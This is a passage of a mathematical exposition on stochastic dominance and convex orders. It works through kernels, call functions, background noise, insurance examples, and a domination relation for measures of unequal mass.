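| Move 1/6 from 4 to 3 and 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The second transfer sends only a quarter of its weight to outcome 1, because outcome 1 is three times as far from 4 as outcome 5 is. The transfer stops at 1/3 because outcome 1 then has all the weight it needs.

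No outcome ever receives more than its final weight, so weight that has moved once never moves again. To find the kernel, divide the weight that went from each outcome of X to each outcome of Y by the original weight:

| From | Share to 1 | Share to 3 | Share to 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 4 |

The mean of each row in this kernel equals the outcome the row starts from, so the kernel shows that every risk-averse person weakly prefers X. Abe's procedure uses only outcomes of X and Y, while some other constructions pass through outcomes that neither distribution has.

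Rothschild and Stiglitz originally defined a discrete spread as a transfer of weight from two inner points to two outer ones, with all four points distinct. One of their lemmas states, falsely, that finitely many such spreads connect any ranked pair of distributions with finitely many outcomes. For example, four-point spreads can't turn 1 for certain into an equal chance of 0 or 2, because the first spread would have to take weight from two points and all the weight is at one. According to Abe, Leshno and colleagues, among others, found an error in the proof but believed the lemma could be saved, until Deb and Seo disproved it in 2011. The lemma is true for three-point spreads, so the three definitions are still equivalent.

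### Why variance misleads

If Y is riskier than X in this sense, Y also has the higher variance, because x² is convex. The converse fails. Suppose A pays −4 with probability 0.1 and 6 with probability 0.9, and B pays 1 or 9 with equal probability. Both have mean 5. B has the higher variance, 16 against 9, but it is not riskier than A in this sense, because A can pay less than 1 and B cannot.

| | A | B |
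|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 16 |
| Expected value of min(x, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected value of min(x, 6) | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −4 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 50% | 4 | 1 |

A has the lower variance, but someone who mainly needs to reach 1 prefers B, while someone who wants money up to 6 prefers A. Both people are risk-averse, so neither gamble dominates the other. A has the larger average deficit for targets between −4 and 2.25, and B has the larger one for targets between 2.25 and 9. Variance summarizes each gamble's spread in a single number, so it doesn't distinguish A's rare large loss from B's frequent moderate one.

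Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking gambles with the same mean by variance agrees with expected utility only when utility is quadratic. For any other concave utility, the two rankings differ for some of these gambles. A strictly concave quadratic utility has a peak, beyond which more money makes the person worse off.

The economist James Tobin suggested that mean and variance might be enough to compare risks within a restricted class of distributions. This is true if the distributions differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch, as normal distributions do. It can fail for other classes in which two parameters identify each distribution. Rothschild and Stiglitz construct such a class, in which some risk-averse people gain from an increase in variance at a constant mean.

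### Adding a risk that loses money in bad times

The condition E[Z | W] ≤ 0 can be hard to check, because it concerns every single value of W. Guan and colleagues replace it with a weaker one. They prove that Y is above X if and only if there are W and Z with finite means such that W has the distribution of Y, W + Z has the distribution of X, and

E[Z | W ≤ x] ≤ 0 for every x with P(W ≤ x) > 0.

If W is a person's wealth, the condition means that, for every wealth level, the added risk Z does not make money on average when W is at or below that level. Suppose W is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and Z is a bet that loses 1 when W is 0 and wins 1 when W is 10. Z averages −1 when W ≤ 0 and 0 overall, so the condition holds. The person ends up with −1 or 11 with equal probability, and no risk-averse person prefers this to 0 or 10. The older condition fails here because Z is positive when W is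 10.

When W has a continuous distribution, we can prove that W + Z is below W by looking at the worst fraction p of outcomes of W. Over these outcomes, W averages ES_p(W) and Z averages at most 0, so W + Z averages at most ES_p(W). The average of W + Z over its own worst fraction p of outcomes is no higher than this, so adding Z does not raise expected shortfall at any level.

The theorem guarantees that some pair W and Z meets the condition, but adding a particular Z can make W worse even when the pair doesn't meet it. Let W be standard normal, and let Z be jointly normal with it, with a mean of at most 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with W. Then W dominates W + Z exactly when ρ ≥ −σ/2. The older condition holds only for ρ = 0, and the new one for every ρ ≥ 0. Both conditions therefore fail when ρ is slightly negative, although Z still adds more risk than it hedges.

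Guan and colleagues apply the result to insurance. For someone who already has a policy, cancelling it means getting the premium back and giving up the payout, so Z is the premium minus the payout. Every risk-averse person weakly prefers to keep the policy if the payout averages at least the premium in the scenarios that remain bad even with insurance. For a loss L, payout I(L) and premium P, the condition is

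E[I(L) | L − I(L) ≥ x] ≥ P for every x that L − I(L) can reach or exceed with positive probability.

Suppose L is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the policy pays 1 whenever the loss is at least 1. The expected payout is 1/e, or about 0.37. As x rises from 0 to 1, the average payout in the condition rises from 1/e to 1, so every risk-averse person would weakly prefer to buy the policy at any premium up to 1/e. They would do so even though a loss just above 1 leaves the policyholder better off than a loss just below 1. An earlier result by Cheung and colleagues excludes such policies because it requires a policy to be attractive at its expected payout for every distribution of losses.

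A policy that costs more than its expected payout cannot attract everyone in the class, since the class includes people who are indifferent to risk. Most commercial insurance costs more than that, so the result mainly applies to subsidised policies and promotional offers.

### When background noise creates dominance

People rarely face a gamble in isolation. They also have uncertain wages, house prices and health costs. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, ask what happens when the same independent risk Z is added to both options, and they prove two results:

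- If X and Y have finite means and E[Y] > E[X], there is a Z for which Y + Z is above X + Z in the first-order sense.
- If X and Y have finite variances and equal means, and Y has the lower variance, there is a Z for which Y + Z is above X + Z in the second-order sense.

Adding further independent noise to Z preserves the ranking. By the second result, there is a background risk under which every risk-averse person prefers A to B, provided the expected utilities exist.

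The reason is that noise blurs the difference between the distribution functions. If Z has density f, then

P(X + Z ≤ s) − P(Y + Z ≤ s) = ∫ (F(t) − G(t)) f(s − t) dt.

The difference F − G may change sign, but its integral is E[Y] − E[X], which is positive. If f is nearly constant over the range where F and G differ, the right-hand side is close to f(s)(E[Y] − E[X]). The second result uses the integrated distribution functions in the same way. The total area between them is half the difference in variance, which is 3.5 for A and B.

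Making this work at every s, including far out in the tails, is the hard part. A normal density does not work in general, because far from its centre it changes by a large factor even over a short interval. Pomatto and colleagues therefore use a normal variable with a large variance and, with a small probability, add further noise that gives the sum thicker tails.

A and B show why the noise must have thick tails. For a person with utility u(x) = −e⁻ˣ, the expected utility is about −5.46 for A and −0.18 for B. Adding independent noise Z multiplies both numbers by E[e⁻ᶻ], so if that expectation is finite, this person still prefers B. A + Z can therefore be above B + Z only if the expectation is infinite, in which case the order no longer covers this person's utility. The result covers people whose expected utility remains finite, such as anyone with bounded utility.

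Pomatto and colleagues also use the second result to characterise a common investment rule. Suppose someone values each gamble at a sure amount, which never rises when a mean-preserving spread is applied to the gamble, and values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. For gambles with all moments finite, the value must be the mean minus k times the variance, for some k ≥ 0. If k is positive, the rule can violate first-order dominance. With k = 1, a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability has a value of 2 − 4 = −2, so the rule ranks it below a sure payoff of 0. Pomatto and colleagues show that if the value respects first-order dominance and adds up over independent gambles, it must be the mean.

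An obvious objection is that the required noise may be far larger than any risk people actually face. Pomatto and colleagues calculate how much is enough for taking a 50–50 bet to first-order dominate refusing it:

| Win | Lose | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | $10 | $3,525 |
| $100 | $50 | $4,551 |
| $100 | $70 | $11,102 |

In the first row, the noise has about 320 times the standard deviation of the bet. If all the amounts are 1,000 times larger, so that the bet wins $12,000 or loses $10,000, the same construction needs noise with a standard deviation of about $3.5 million. These figures are upper bounds, since less noise might be enough. Pomatto and colleagues give no such figures for the second-order result, so it's unclear how much noise A and B would need.

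The objection is weaker for small bets. The risk in someone's job or house could plausibly have a standard deviation of a few thousand dollars. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) argues that ordinary background risk is enough to make many small favourable bets dominant, including some that people often refuse, such as an equal chance of winning $11 or losing $10. If their background risk is large enough, people who refuse this bet are either violating first-order dominance or judging the bet without considering their other risks.

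## The increasing convex order and how the orders fit together

Second-order dominance ranks payoffs for people who dislike risk. Insurers usually work with losses, where larger values and more uncertainty are both worse. The increasing convex order, which actuaries call the stop-loss order, ranks losses on this basis. Y is above X in this order if E[f(Y)] ≥ E[f(X)] for every increasing convex function f for which both expectations exist. A loss can be higher because it is larger, more spread out, or both.

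### The test on call functions

Under an insurance policy with deductible t, the policyholder bears the first t of a loss and the insurer pays the rest. The insurer's expected payment on a loss X is the call function

C_X(t) = E[max(X − t, 0)] = ∫ₜ^∞ P(X > s) ds.

The name comes from finance, where max(x − t, 0) is the payoff of a call option with strike price t. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) describes C_X(t) as the pure premium of a stop-loss contract, meaning the premium that just covers expected claims. Y is above X in the increasing convex order exactly when C_X(t) ≤ C_Y(t) for every t. So Y is the worse loss if expected claims are at least as high under Y as under X for every deductible t.

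One direction is immediate, because max(x − t, 0) is itself an increasing convex function of x. For the other, list the outcomes of X and Y together as x₁ < … < xₙ. Let sᵢ be the slope of f between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, and set s₀ = 0. At every outcome,

f(x) = f(x₁) + Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) max(x − xᵢ, 0), summed over i = 1, …, n − 1.

The slopes of an increasing convex function are never negative and never decrease, so no coefficient in the sum is negative. The conclusion then follows as it did for capped utilities in the second-order test. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. If f has no lower bound, we first replace it with max(f, −n), which is still increasing and convex, and then let n go to infinity.

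Convex functions that are not increasing also need the mirrored pieces max(t − x, 0), which *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) includes. (*The sharp one-dimensional convex sub-Gaussian comparison constant* (2026) gives a formula without them for every convex function on the line, but it fails for x².) When the means are equal, these pieces add no new conditions, because

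E[max(t − X, 0)] = C_X(t) + t − E[X].

So Y is above X in the convex order exactly when the means are equal and C_X(t) ≤ C_Y(t) for every t. Guéant also lists the equivalent condition that E|X − t| ≤ E|Y − t| for every t, which can be used without checking the means separately.

Take X equally likely to be 2 or 4, and Y equally likely to be 1 or 6, now as losses in thousands of dollars. First-order dominance does not rank them, but the increasing convex order puts Y above X:

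| Deductible t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_X(t) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C_Y(t) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Checking t = 1 and t = 6, the outcomes of the higher distribution, would have been enough, for the same reason that a few targets are enough in the second-order test.

Expected shortfall also gives a test for this order. Y is above X exactly when, for every p, the average of the largest fraction p of losses is at least as high under Y as under X. The running totals, now added from the largest loss down, are 4 and 6 for X and 6 and 7 for Y, so Y is above X.

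Kertz and Rösler, in *Complete Lattices of Probability Measures with Applications to Martingale Theory*, relate these averages to a gambler with perfect foresight who stops a martingale at its maximum. If the martingale's final value has the distribution of X, the averages of the top outcomes of X, taken over all p, are the quantiles of the highest distribution that this maximum can have. Y is therefore above X in the increasing convex order exactly when the highest distribution of the maximum for Y first-order dominates the one for X.

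Kertz and Rösler also show that any two distributions have a least upper bound in this order, and its call function is the larger of the two call functions at each t. This is useful when an insurer has two models of a loss and doesn't know which is right. Suppose the loss is 3 for certain under one model, and 0 or 4 with equal probability under the other. The larger call function has slope −1 up to t = 2, slope −1/2 from there to t = 4, and slope 0 afterwards. The slope at t is minus the probability of exceeding t, so this is the call function of an equal chance of 2 or 4. Premiums based on that distribution cover expected claims under either model at every deductible. Premiums based on any distribution lower in the order would fall short at some deductible under at least one of the models.

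### Losses and payoffs are mirror images

X is below Y in the increasing convex order exactly when −X second-order dominates −Y. If f is increasing and convex, then u(z) = −f(−z) is increasing and concave, because its graph is the graph of f flipped left to right and then upside down. Every increasing concave u comes from exactly one such f. Since E[u(−X)] = −E[f(X)], the inequality E[f(X)] ≤ E[f(Y)] is the same as E[u(−X)] ≥ E[u(−Y)].

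Adding the same initial wealth w to both sides does not change the comparison. So if X is below Y, every risk-averse person with wealth w weakly prefers facing the loss X, which leaves w − X, to facing the loss Y, which leaves w − Y.

The mirror relation carries results about second-order dominance over to losses. For example, Guan and colleagues use it to turn their condition on added risks into one for losses. Y is above X exactly when there are W and Z such that W has the distribution of X, W + Z has the distribution of Y, and

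E[Z | W ≥ x] ≥ 0 for every x with P(W ≥ x) > 0.

If W is an insurer's existing loss and Z is the net cost of a new contract, the condition means that the contract does not make money on average when the existing loss is at least x. Every risk-averse owner then weakly prefers to do without it. The contract may still make money when the existing loss is small.

### Moving up and spreading out

For distributions with finite means, Y is above X in the increasing convex order exactly when some kernel σ turns X into Y and the mean m(x) of σ(x) is at least x for every x. Kertz and Rösler prove this even when the mean may be −∞.

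The easy direction again follows from Jensen's inequality. If f is increasing and convex, its average under σ(x) is at least f(m(x)), which is at least f(x).

For the other direction, we can build the kernel in two stages, an upward move and then a mean-preserving spread. Raise every outcome of X below some floor c to c, and choose c so that the result, Z = max(X, c), has the same mean as Y. (If X already has that mean, leave it alone.) Now compare call functions:

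- For t ≥ c, the floor makes no difference, so C_Z(t) = C_X(t) ≤ C_Y(t).
- For t < c, Z is always above t, so C_Z(t) = E[Z] − t = E[Y] − t. This is at most C_Y(t), because max(y − t, 0) is never less than y − t.

Z and Y have equal means and ordered call functions, so Strassen's theorem gives a mean-preserving kernel from Z to Y. The upward step moves x to some z ≥ x, and the kernel then spreads the mass at z while keeping its mean at z, so m(x) ≥ x.

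Kertz and Rösler show that the floor gives the least spread-out intermediate distribution, in the sense that any other distribution that could follow the upward step is a mean-preserving spread of it. *Optimal Loss Allocation and Reflected Free Boundaries in Systemic Risk* (Guo and Yan, 2026) uses the mirror image of the floor, a cap, in a model where a planner must divide the losses from failed banks among the survivors. Cutting the largest reserves down to a common cap produces a distribution that second-order dominates the result of any other way to take the same average amount from the banks' reserves.

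The spread can also come first. Given any kernel σ from X to Y with m(x) ≥ x, shifting each distribution σ(x) down by m(x) − x gives a mean-preserving kernel. The shift never raises an outcome, so the resulting distribution is below Y in the first-order sense, and an upward kernel takes it to Y.

For {2, 4} and {1, 6}, we can move up to {2, 5} first:

- The upward kernel sends 4 to 5 and leaves 2 in place.
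- The mean-preserving kernel sends 2 to 1 with probability 4/5 and to 6 with probability 1/5. It sends 5 to 1 with probability 1/5 and to 6 with probability 4/5.

Or we can spread to {1, 5} first:

- The mean-preserving kernel sends 2 to 1 with probability 3/4 and to 5 with probability 1/4. It sends 4 to 1 with probability 1/4 and to 5 with probability 3/4.
- The upward kernel sends 5 to 6 and leaves 1 in place.

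*Separation Theorems for Increasing Convex and Weak 3-Convex Orders* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2026) constructs an intermediate distribution for the second route directly from the call functions. When Y has a lowest outcome, here 1, the new call function follows C_X up to that outcome, then the straight line that touches C_Y from below, and then C_Y after the point of contact. In the example, the line runs from height 2 at t = 1 to 0 at t = 6. Its slope is −0.4, so the intermediate distribution has weight 0.6 at 1 and 0.4 at 6. Moving weight 0.1 from 1 to 6 then gives Y.

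These routes, and the one that uses a floor at 3, give different combined kernels:

| Route | Intermediate distribution | From 2: shares to 1 and 6 | From 4: shares to 1 and 6 | m(2), m(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then spread | {2, 5} | 4/5, 1/5 | 1/5, 4/5 | 2, 5 |
| Up, then spread | {3, 4} | 3/5, 2/5 | 2/5, 3/5 | 3, 4 |
| Spread, then up | {1, 5} | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 2.25, 4.75 |
| Spread, then up | 1 with weight 0.6, 6 with weight 0.4 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 2.67, 4.33 |

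Each kernel is enough on its own to prove the ranking. In every row, m(x) exceeds x by 0.5 on average, which is the difference between the means of Y and X.

With more outcomes it may be easier to let a computer find the kernel. Guéant gives a linear program for the convex order. Suppose X has weight pᵢ at xᵢ and Y has weight qⱼ at yⱼ, and let πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the weight that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. The constraints are

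Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = pᵢ, Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = qⱼ and Σⱼ πᵢⱼ yⱼ = pᵢxᵢ.

For the increasing convex order, the last equation becomes Σⱼ πᵢⱼ yⱼ ≥ pᵢxᵢ. Dividing πᵢⱼ by pᵢ gives the kernel.

When two steps are joined, the second must depend only on the intermediate outcome. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let Z always be 1, and let Y be 2 when X is 0 and 0 when X is 1. Then Z is never below X, and the mean of Y given Z is Z. But the mean of Y given X = 1 is 0, so this coupling fails the requirement that the mean of Y given X be at least X. Su and colleagues point out that Müller and Rüschendorf overlooked this possibility in an earlier proof. Applying one kernel after another avoids the problem, because the distribution of Y then depends only on Z. In this example, Y would be 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the value of X.

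Su and colleagues also study the weak 3-convex order, which compares distributions with equal means by the expected square of max(X − t, 0). They prove that any move up in this order can be split into a mean-preserving spread followed by a move up in the same order that leaves the variance unchanged. A counterexample shows that the reverse sequence is sometimes impossible.

The two operations also work for outcomes with several dimensions. *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2017) uses them to find the most profitable way to sell several goods to one buyer. Under any selling scheme in which the buyer has no reason to lie, the buyer's utility is an increasing convex function of the values they place on the goods. Therefore, neither moving weight to higher values nor spreading it out lowers the buyer's expected utility.

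### Comparing the orders on one graph

The difference between the two call functions,

D(t) = C_Y(t) − C_X(t),

is enough to test all four orders. For very high t, D is close to 0. For very low t, each call function is close to the mean minus t, so D is close to E[Y] − E[X]. The orders differ in what D may do in between.

| Y is above X in the | Condition on D |
|---|---|
| First-order sense | D never rises as t increases |
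| Increasing convex order | D is never below 0 |
| Second-order sense | D is never above E[Y] − E[X] |
| Convex order | D is never below 0, and E[Y] = E[X] |

The first condition holds because the slope of D at t is P(X > t) − P(Y > t). The third follows from min(x, t) = x − max(x − t, 0), which gives

E[min(Y, t)] − E[min(X, t)] = E[Y] − E[X] − D(t).

For X on {2, 4} and Y on {1, 6}, D starts at 0.5, rises to 1 and then falls to 0. D is never negative, so Y is above X in the increasing convex order. Y is not above X in the first-order sense, because D rises, or in the second-order sense, because D exceeds its starting value of 0.5.

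If D never rises, it stays between E[Y] − E[X] and 0, so first-order dominance implies both weaker orders. For two different distributions with finite means, the implications are:

| What we know | Increasing convex order | Second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Y first-order dominates X | Y is above X | Y is above X |
| Y is a mean-preserving spread of X | Y is above X | Y is below X |
| Y is above X in the increasing convex order and has a higher mean | Y is above X | Y is above X, or the pair is unranked |
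| Y is above X in the second-order sense and has a higher mean | Y is above X, or the pair is unranked | Y is above X |

The last two rows omit the possibility that Y is below X because the distribution with the higher mean cannot be below the other under either order.

Y can be above X in both weaker orders without first-order dominating X. This happens, for example, when X is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 3 and Y is equally likely to be 1, 1.9 or 4.

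| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals from the lowest outcome | 0, 2, 5 | 1, 2.9, 6.9 |
| Running totals from the highest outcome | 3, 5, 5 | 4, 5.9, 6.9 |
| Probability of at least 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first row shows that everyone who wants more money and is risk-averse prefers Y, and the second shows the same for everyone who wants more money and likes risk. Someone who only needs to reach 2 still prefers X. Their utility is a step function, which is neither convex nor concave, nor the sum of an increasing convex function and an increasing concave one. On the graph, D stays between 0 and 0.63 but rises from 0.30 to 0.33 as t goes from 1.9 to 2.

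### When an order has a kernel description

Each of the four orders has a definition by functions and another by kernels. To see when this is possible in general, start with a class of functions and the order it defines. Mosler and Scarsini consider the kernels that respect the class, meaning that

f(x) ≤ ∫ f dσ(x) for every x and every f in the class.

Such a kernel sends each point x to a distribution above x. Averaging over the distribution of X shows that the kernel also moves that distribution up. The remaining question is whether every ranked pair of distributions has such a kernel.

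The answer depends on whether the class is closed under maxima, meaning that max(f, g) is in the class whenever f and g are. Mosler and Scarsini quote a 1966 theorem by Meyer for compact spaces, such as bounded closed intervals. Under this theorem, every ranked pair has a kernel if the class consists of continuous functions, contains the positive constants, and is closed under maxima, sums and multiplication by positive numbers. The maximum of two convex functions is convex, and the maximum of two increasing functions is increasing, so convex functions and increasing convex functions both qualify.

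Concave functions are closed under minima instead, so their kernel runs from the higher distribution to the lower and sends each point to a distribution below it. This is why the kernel for second-order dominance starts from the preferred gamble and makes it worse. Increasing functions are closed under both maxima and minima, so first-order dominance has both an upward kernel from the lower distribution to the higher and a downward kernel from the higher to the lower.

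It is easy to see why kernels require closure. Suppose f and g are in the class and σ respects it. Then

∫ max(f, g) dσ(x) ≥ max(∫ f dσ(x), ∫ g dσ(x)) ≥ max(f(x), g(x)).

So if every ranked pair has a kernel, the expectation of max(f, g) never falls as we move up the order. If the class contains every function with that property, it contains max(f, g).

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, prove that closure is both necessary and sufficient, and connect it to an optimization problem. Given a distribution μ and a payoff function f, choose a distribution ν below μ to make the expectation of f as large as possible. Let V(μ) be that maximum. For a suitable class of functions on a compact space, including all constants and closed under sums, positive multiples and certain limits, the following are equivalent:

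- The class is closed under minima.
- For every f, V is affine: its value at a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of its values at each.
- Whenever ν is below μ, some kernel turns μ into ν and sends each point to a distribution below it.
- For every f, the pairs of a starting distribution μ and an optimal ν form a convex set. If μ has to come from a given closed convex set, the extreme points of the set of pairs, those that are not mixtures of others, combine an extreme μ with an extreme optimal ν for that μ.

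All four have versions for kernels that move up, with maxima in place of minima.

The first three conditions all fail in the following example. Let the class be the convex functions on [0, 2], so that "ν is below μ" means that μ is a mean-preserving spread of ν. Let f(x) = min(x, 2 − x), which is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends. It is the minimum of two convex functions but is not convex, so the class isn't closed under minima. Nothing else lies below the point mass at 0, so V is 0 there, and the same holds for the point mass at 2. If μ gives 0 and 2 equal probability, the point mass at 1 lies below μ, so V is 1 at μ, although the average of V over the two point masses is 0. The only kernel that takes μ to the point mass at 1 sends both 0 and 2 to 1, and the point mass at 1 is not below the point mass at 0 in the convex order, because their means differ.

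Closure under minima makes the problem easy because we can solve it separately at each point. Let f̄(x) be the smallest value at x of any function in the class that is nowhere below f. (For concave functions, f̄ is the concave envelope of f.) Closure ensures that f̄ is itself in the class, so for every ν below μ,

∫ f dν ≤ ∫ f̄ dν ≤ ∫ f̄ dμ.

Yang and Yang use duality to show that some ν reaches this bound, so V(μ) = ∫ f̄ dμ, which is affine in μ. Choosing an optimal distribution for each single point x gives a kernel, and applying this kernel to μ gives an optimal ν. If f has only one optimal ν, that ν must come from the kernel. Every other distribution below μ is a limit of mixtures of such unique optima, and the corresponding limit of mixtures of their kernels gives its kernel.

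The condition also rules out a kernel description for some orders. Suppose we rank Y above X only when it is above X in both the increasing convex and second-order senses. A distribution that second-order dominates the certain outcome x has no outcome below x, so any kernel that respects this order must be an upward kernel. But {1, 1.9, 4} is above {0, 2, 3} in both senses without first-order dominating it, so that pair has no such kernel.

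In two dimensions, checking the one-dimensional convex order for every weighted sum of the coordinates is not enough to establish the convex order. Guéant describes a counterexample due to Pinelis. X is equally likely to be at each of the midpoints of a triangle's three edges. Y is at each corner with probability 1/6 and at the centre with probability 1/2. Every weighted sum of the coordinates is higher in the convex order under Y than under X. But no mean-preserving kernel turns X into Y, because weight at the midpoint of an edge can spread only along that edge if it is to stay in the triangle and keep its mean, so none of it can reach the centre. For normal distributions with the same mean, this check is enough, and it amounts to comparing the variance of every weighted sum.

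### Choosing an order

To choose between the orders for a pair of distributions with finite means:

1. Decide whether larger numbers are better, as with payoffs, or worse, as with losses.
2. Compare the means. If they are equal, use the convex order, since first-order dominance can't rank two different distributions with the same mean. A risk-averse person prefers the lower distribution in the convex order whether the numbers are payoffs or losses.
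3. If the means differ, test first-order dominance. If it ranks the pair, stop, because the conclusion then holds whatever people think about risk.
4. If it doesn't, use what is known about attitudes to risk:

| Numbers | Attitude to risk | Order | Preferred distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Averse | Second-order | Higher |
| Payoffs | Seeking | Increasing convex | Higher |
| Losses | Averse | Increasing convex | Lower |
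| Losses | Seeking | Second-order | Lower |

If the order in the table does not rank the pair, another row will not help, because that row describes different people. For example, every risk-averse person would rather lose 2 or 4 than lose 1 or 6. If the same numbers are payoffs, risk-averse people disagree, because {1, 6} has the higher mean but the lower worst outcome. The increasing convex order still ranks {1, 6} higher, but for payoffs this shows only that people who like risk would choose it.

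## Domination between measures of different mass

The increasing convex order compares measures of equal mass. Unequal masses arise when part of a population has left a process and the question is who has the better remainder. Suppose two companies each started with 1,000 potential customers, and customers who bought the product have left the list. For each remaining customer, the company has an estimated probability that the product would suit them. The first company has 200 customers at 0.4 and 200 at 0.6. The second has 400 at 0.2, 300 at 0.5 and 100 at 1. Counted in thousands, these are two measures on [0, 1]:

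- λ has weight 0.2 at 0.4 and 0.2 at 0.6. Its mass is 0.4 and its mean is 0.5.
- μ has weight 0.4 at 0.2, 0.3 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1. Its mass is 0.8 and its mean is 0.4125.

Rescaling both measures to mass 1 would let us apply the usual orders, but it gives a poor answer here. Since μ has the lower mean, it can't be above λ in the first-order or increasing convex order after rescaling. Its mean is low only because of the 400 customers at 0.2, whom the second company can ignore.

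Arieli and colleagues face this problem when they compare two policies for their sender, because a policy that persuades more people now leaves a smaller measure for later. They separately count the payoff from people who have already adopted, and compare the remaining measures using a relation they call domination.

### The definition in three steps

μ dominates λ if there are an upward kernel κ and a mean-preserving kernel ρ such that

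ρ∘κ∘λ = φ for some sub-measure φ of μ.

The kernel written on the right acts first, so λ moves up, then spreads, and the result has to fit inside μ. For the two companies:

1. The upward kernel moves 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.75. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.625.
2. The mean-preserving kernel splits the weight at 0.75 equally between 0.5 and 1, and leaves the weight at 0.5 in place.
3. The result has weight 0.3 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1. μ has at least that much at both outcomes, so the result is a sub-measure of μ.

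| Outcome | λ | After moving up | After spreading | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each step helps, or at least does not harm, a company that can choose whom to approach. Moving weight up means the product suits more people. Spreading weight means the company learns more about its customers. For example, among 200 people who each have a 0.75 chance of being suited by the product, it finds 100 whom the product certainly suits and 100 whose chance is 0.5. The unused weight in μ is extra customers.

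Nutz and Stebegg (2016) had already studied a version of this relation in *Canonical Supermartingale Couplings*, in which measures move down, spread out and fit inside a larger measure. Replacing every outcome x by −x turns their relation into domination.

### What each part of the definition adds

Without the spread, only the upward kernel remains, and the definition reduces to first-order dominance between measures of different mass. λ and μ don't satisfy this condition, because the tail weight at 0.6 is 0.2 for λ but only 0.1 for μ. λ's weight at 0.6 could only move to 1, where μ has half as much weight.

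Without the upward move, λ has to spread into a sub-measure of μ with its mean unchanged. Beiglböck and Juillet (2012), in *On a problem of optimal transport under marginal martingale constraints*, call this relation the extended convex order. As *A construction of the left-curtain coupling* (2021) puts it, a martingale carries the smaller measure into the larger one "without necessarily covering all of" it. λ and μ satisfy even this stricter relation, by a different kernel:

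| From | Share to 0.2 | Share to 0.5 | Share to 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.6 |

The total is about 0.067 at 0.2, 0.293 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 1, which fits inside μ, so this pair doesn't need the upward move. The move becomes necessary if the second company loses its 400 customers at 0.2. What remains of μ then has mass 0.4, the same as λ, so a mean-preserving kernel would have to map λ onto all of it. That is impossible, because what remains has mean 0.625 and λ has mean 0.5. The original two-step route still works because it never used the weight at 0.2.

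Using a sub-measure allows μ to have more mass than λ, but not less. Kernels preserve mass, so a kernel can't turn λ into the whole of μ when their masses differ. For example, a measure with weight 0.3 at outcome 1 doesn't dominate λ, even though outcome 1 is higher than every outcome in λ, because λ has 0.1 more mass than that measure.

Extra mass doesn't make up for low outcomes either. Suppose the 200 customers at 0.6 were at 0.8 instead. The best 0.2 of μ, half at 0.5 and half at 1, has mean 0.75, so no part of μ with mass 0.2 has a mean as high as 0.8. Domination would therefore fail, even though μ has twice the mass of λ.

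### The older orders as special cases

If λ and μ have equal mass, the only sub-measure of μ with that mass is μ itself. Domination then means that μ can be obtained from λ by moving mass up and spreading it, which is the increasing convex order. Arieli and colleagues state this equivalence without proof, since their argument doesn't depend on it. The equivalence follows from the kernel description of that order.

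If the means are also equal, no weight can have moved up, because an upward move raises the mean and the spread leaves it unchanged. Only the mean-preserving kernel is left, so domination becomes the Blackwell order, which is the convex order on posteriors.

First-order dominance is the case in which the mean-preserving kernel moves no mass. It implies domination whether or not the total masses are equal. The converse is false, and λ and μ are a counterexample.

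Adding the missing weight to λ makes the masses equal, as it did for first-order dominance. On [0, 1], this weight can go at 0, the worst outcome, because from there it can move up to match whatever part of μ the original λ left unused. Therefore μ dominates λ exactly when μ is above the enlarged λ in the increasing convex order. For the two companies, the added weight is 0.4, and it moves from 0 up to 0.2.

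### What "second-order" means here

Arieli and colleagues write that domination extends "first and second-order stochastic domination". By "second-order" they mean the Blackwell direction, in which the more spread-out measure is higher, the reverse of the convention in portfolio theory. In a proof in the July 2024 version of the paper, for example, they write that a point mass that has been spread out "second-order stochastically dominates" the original point mass.

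The statement would be false if second-order dominance were read in the portfolio sense. In that sense, a certain outcome of 0.5 dominates an equal chance of 0 or 1, since every risk-averse person prefers it. But the point mass at 0.5 doesn't dominate the measure with equal weight at 0 and 1 in the sense of Arieli and colleagues, because the weight at 1 would have to move down.

Nutz and Stebegg use "second stochastic order" for another order, in which the measure ranked higher is more spread out, has a lower mean, or both. Naming each order after the functions that define it avoids the confusion. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025), for example, uses "increasing concave order" as its main name for the portfolio version.

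### Searching for the kernels with a linear program

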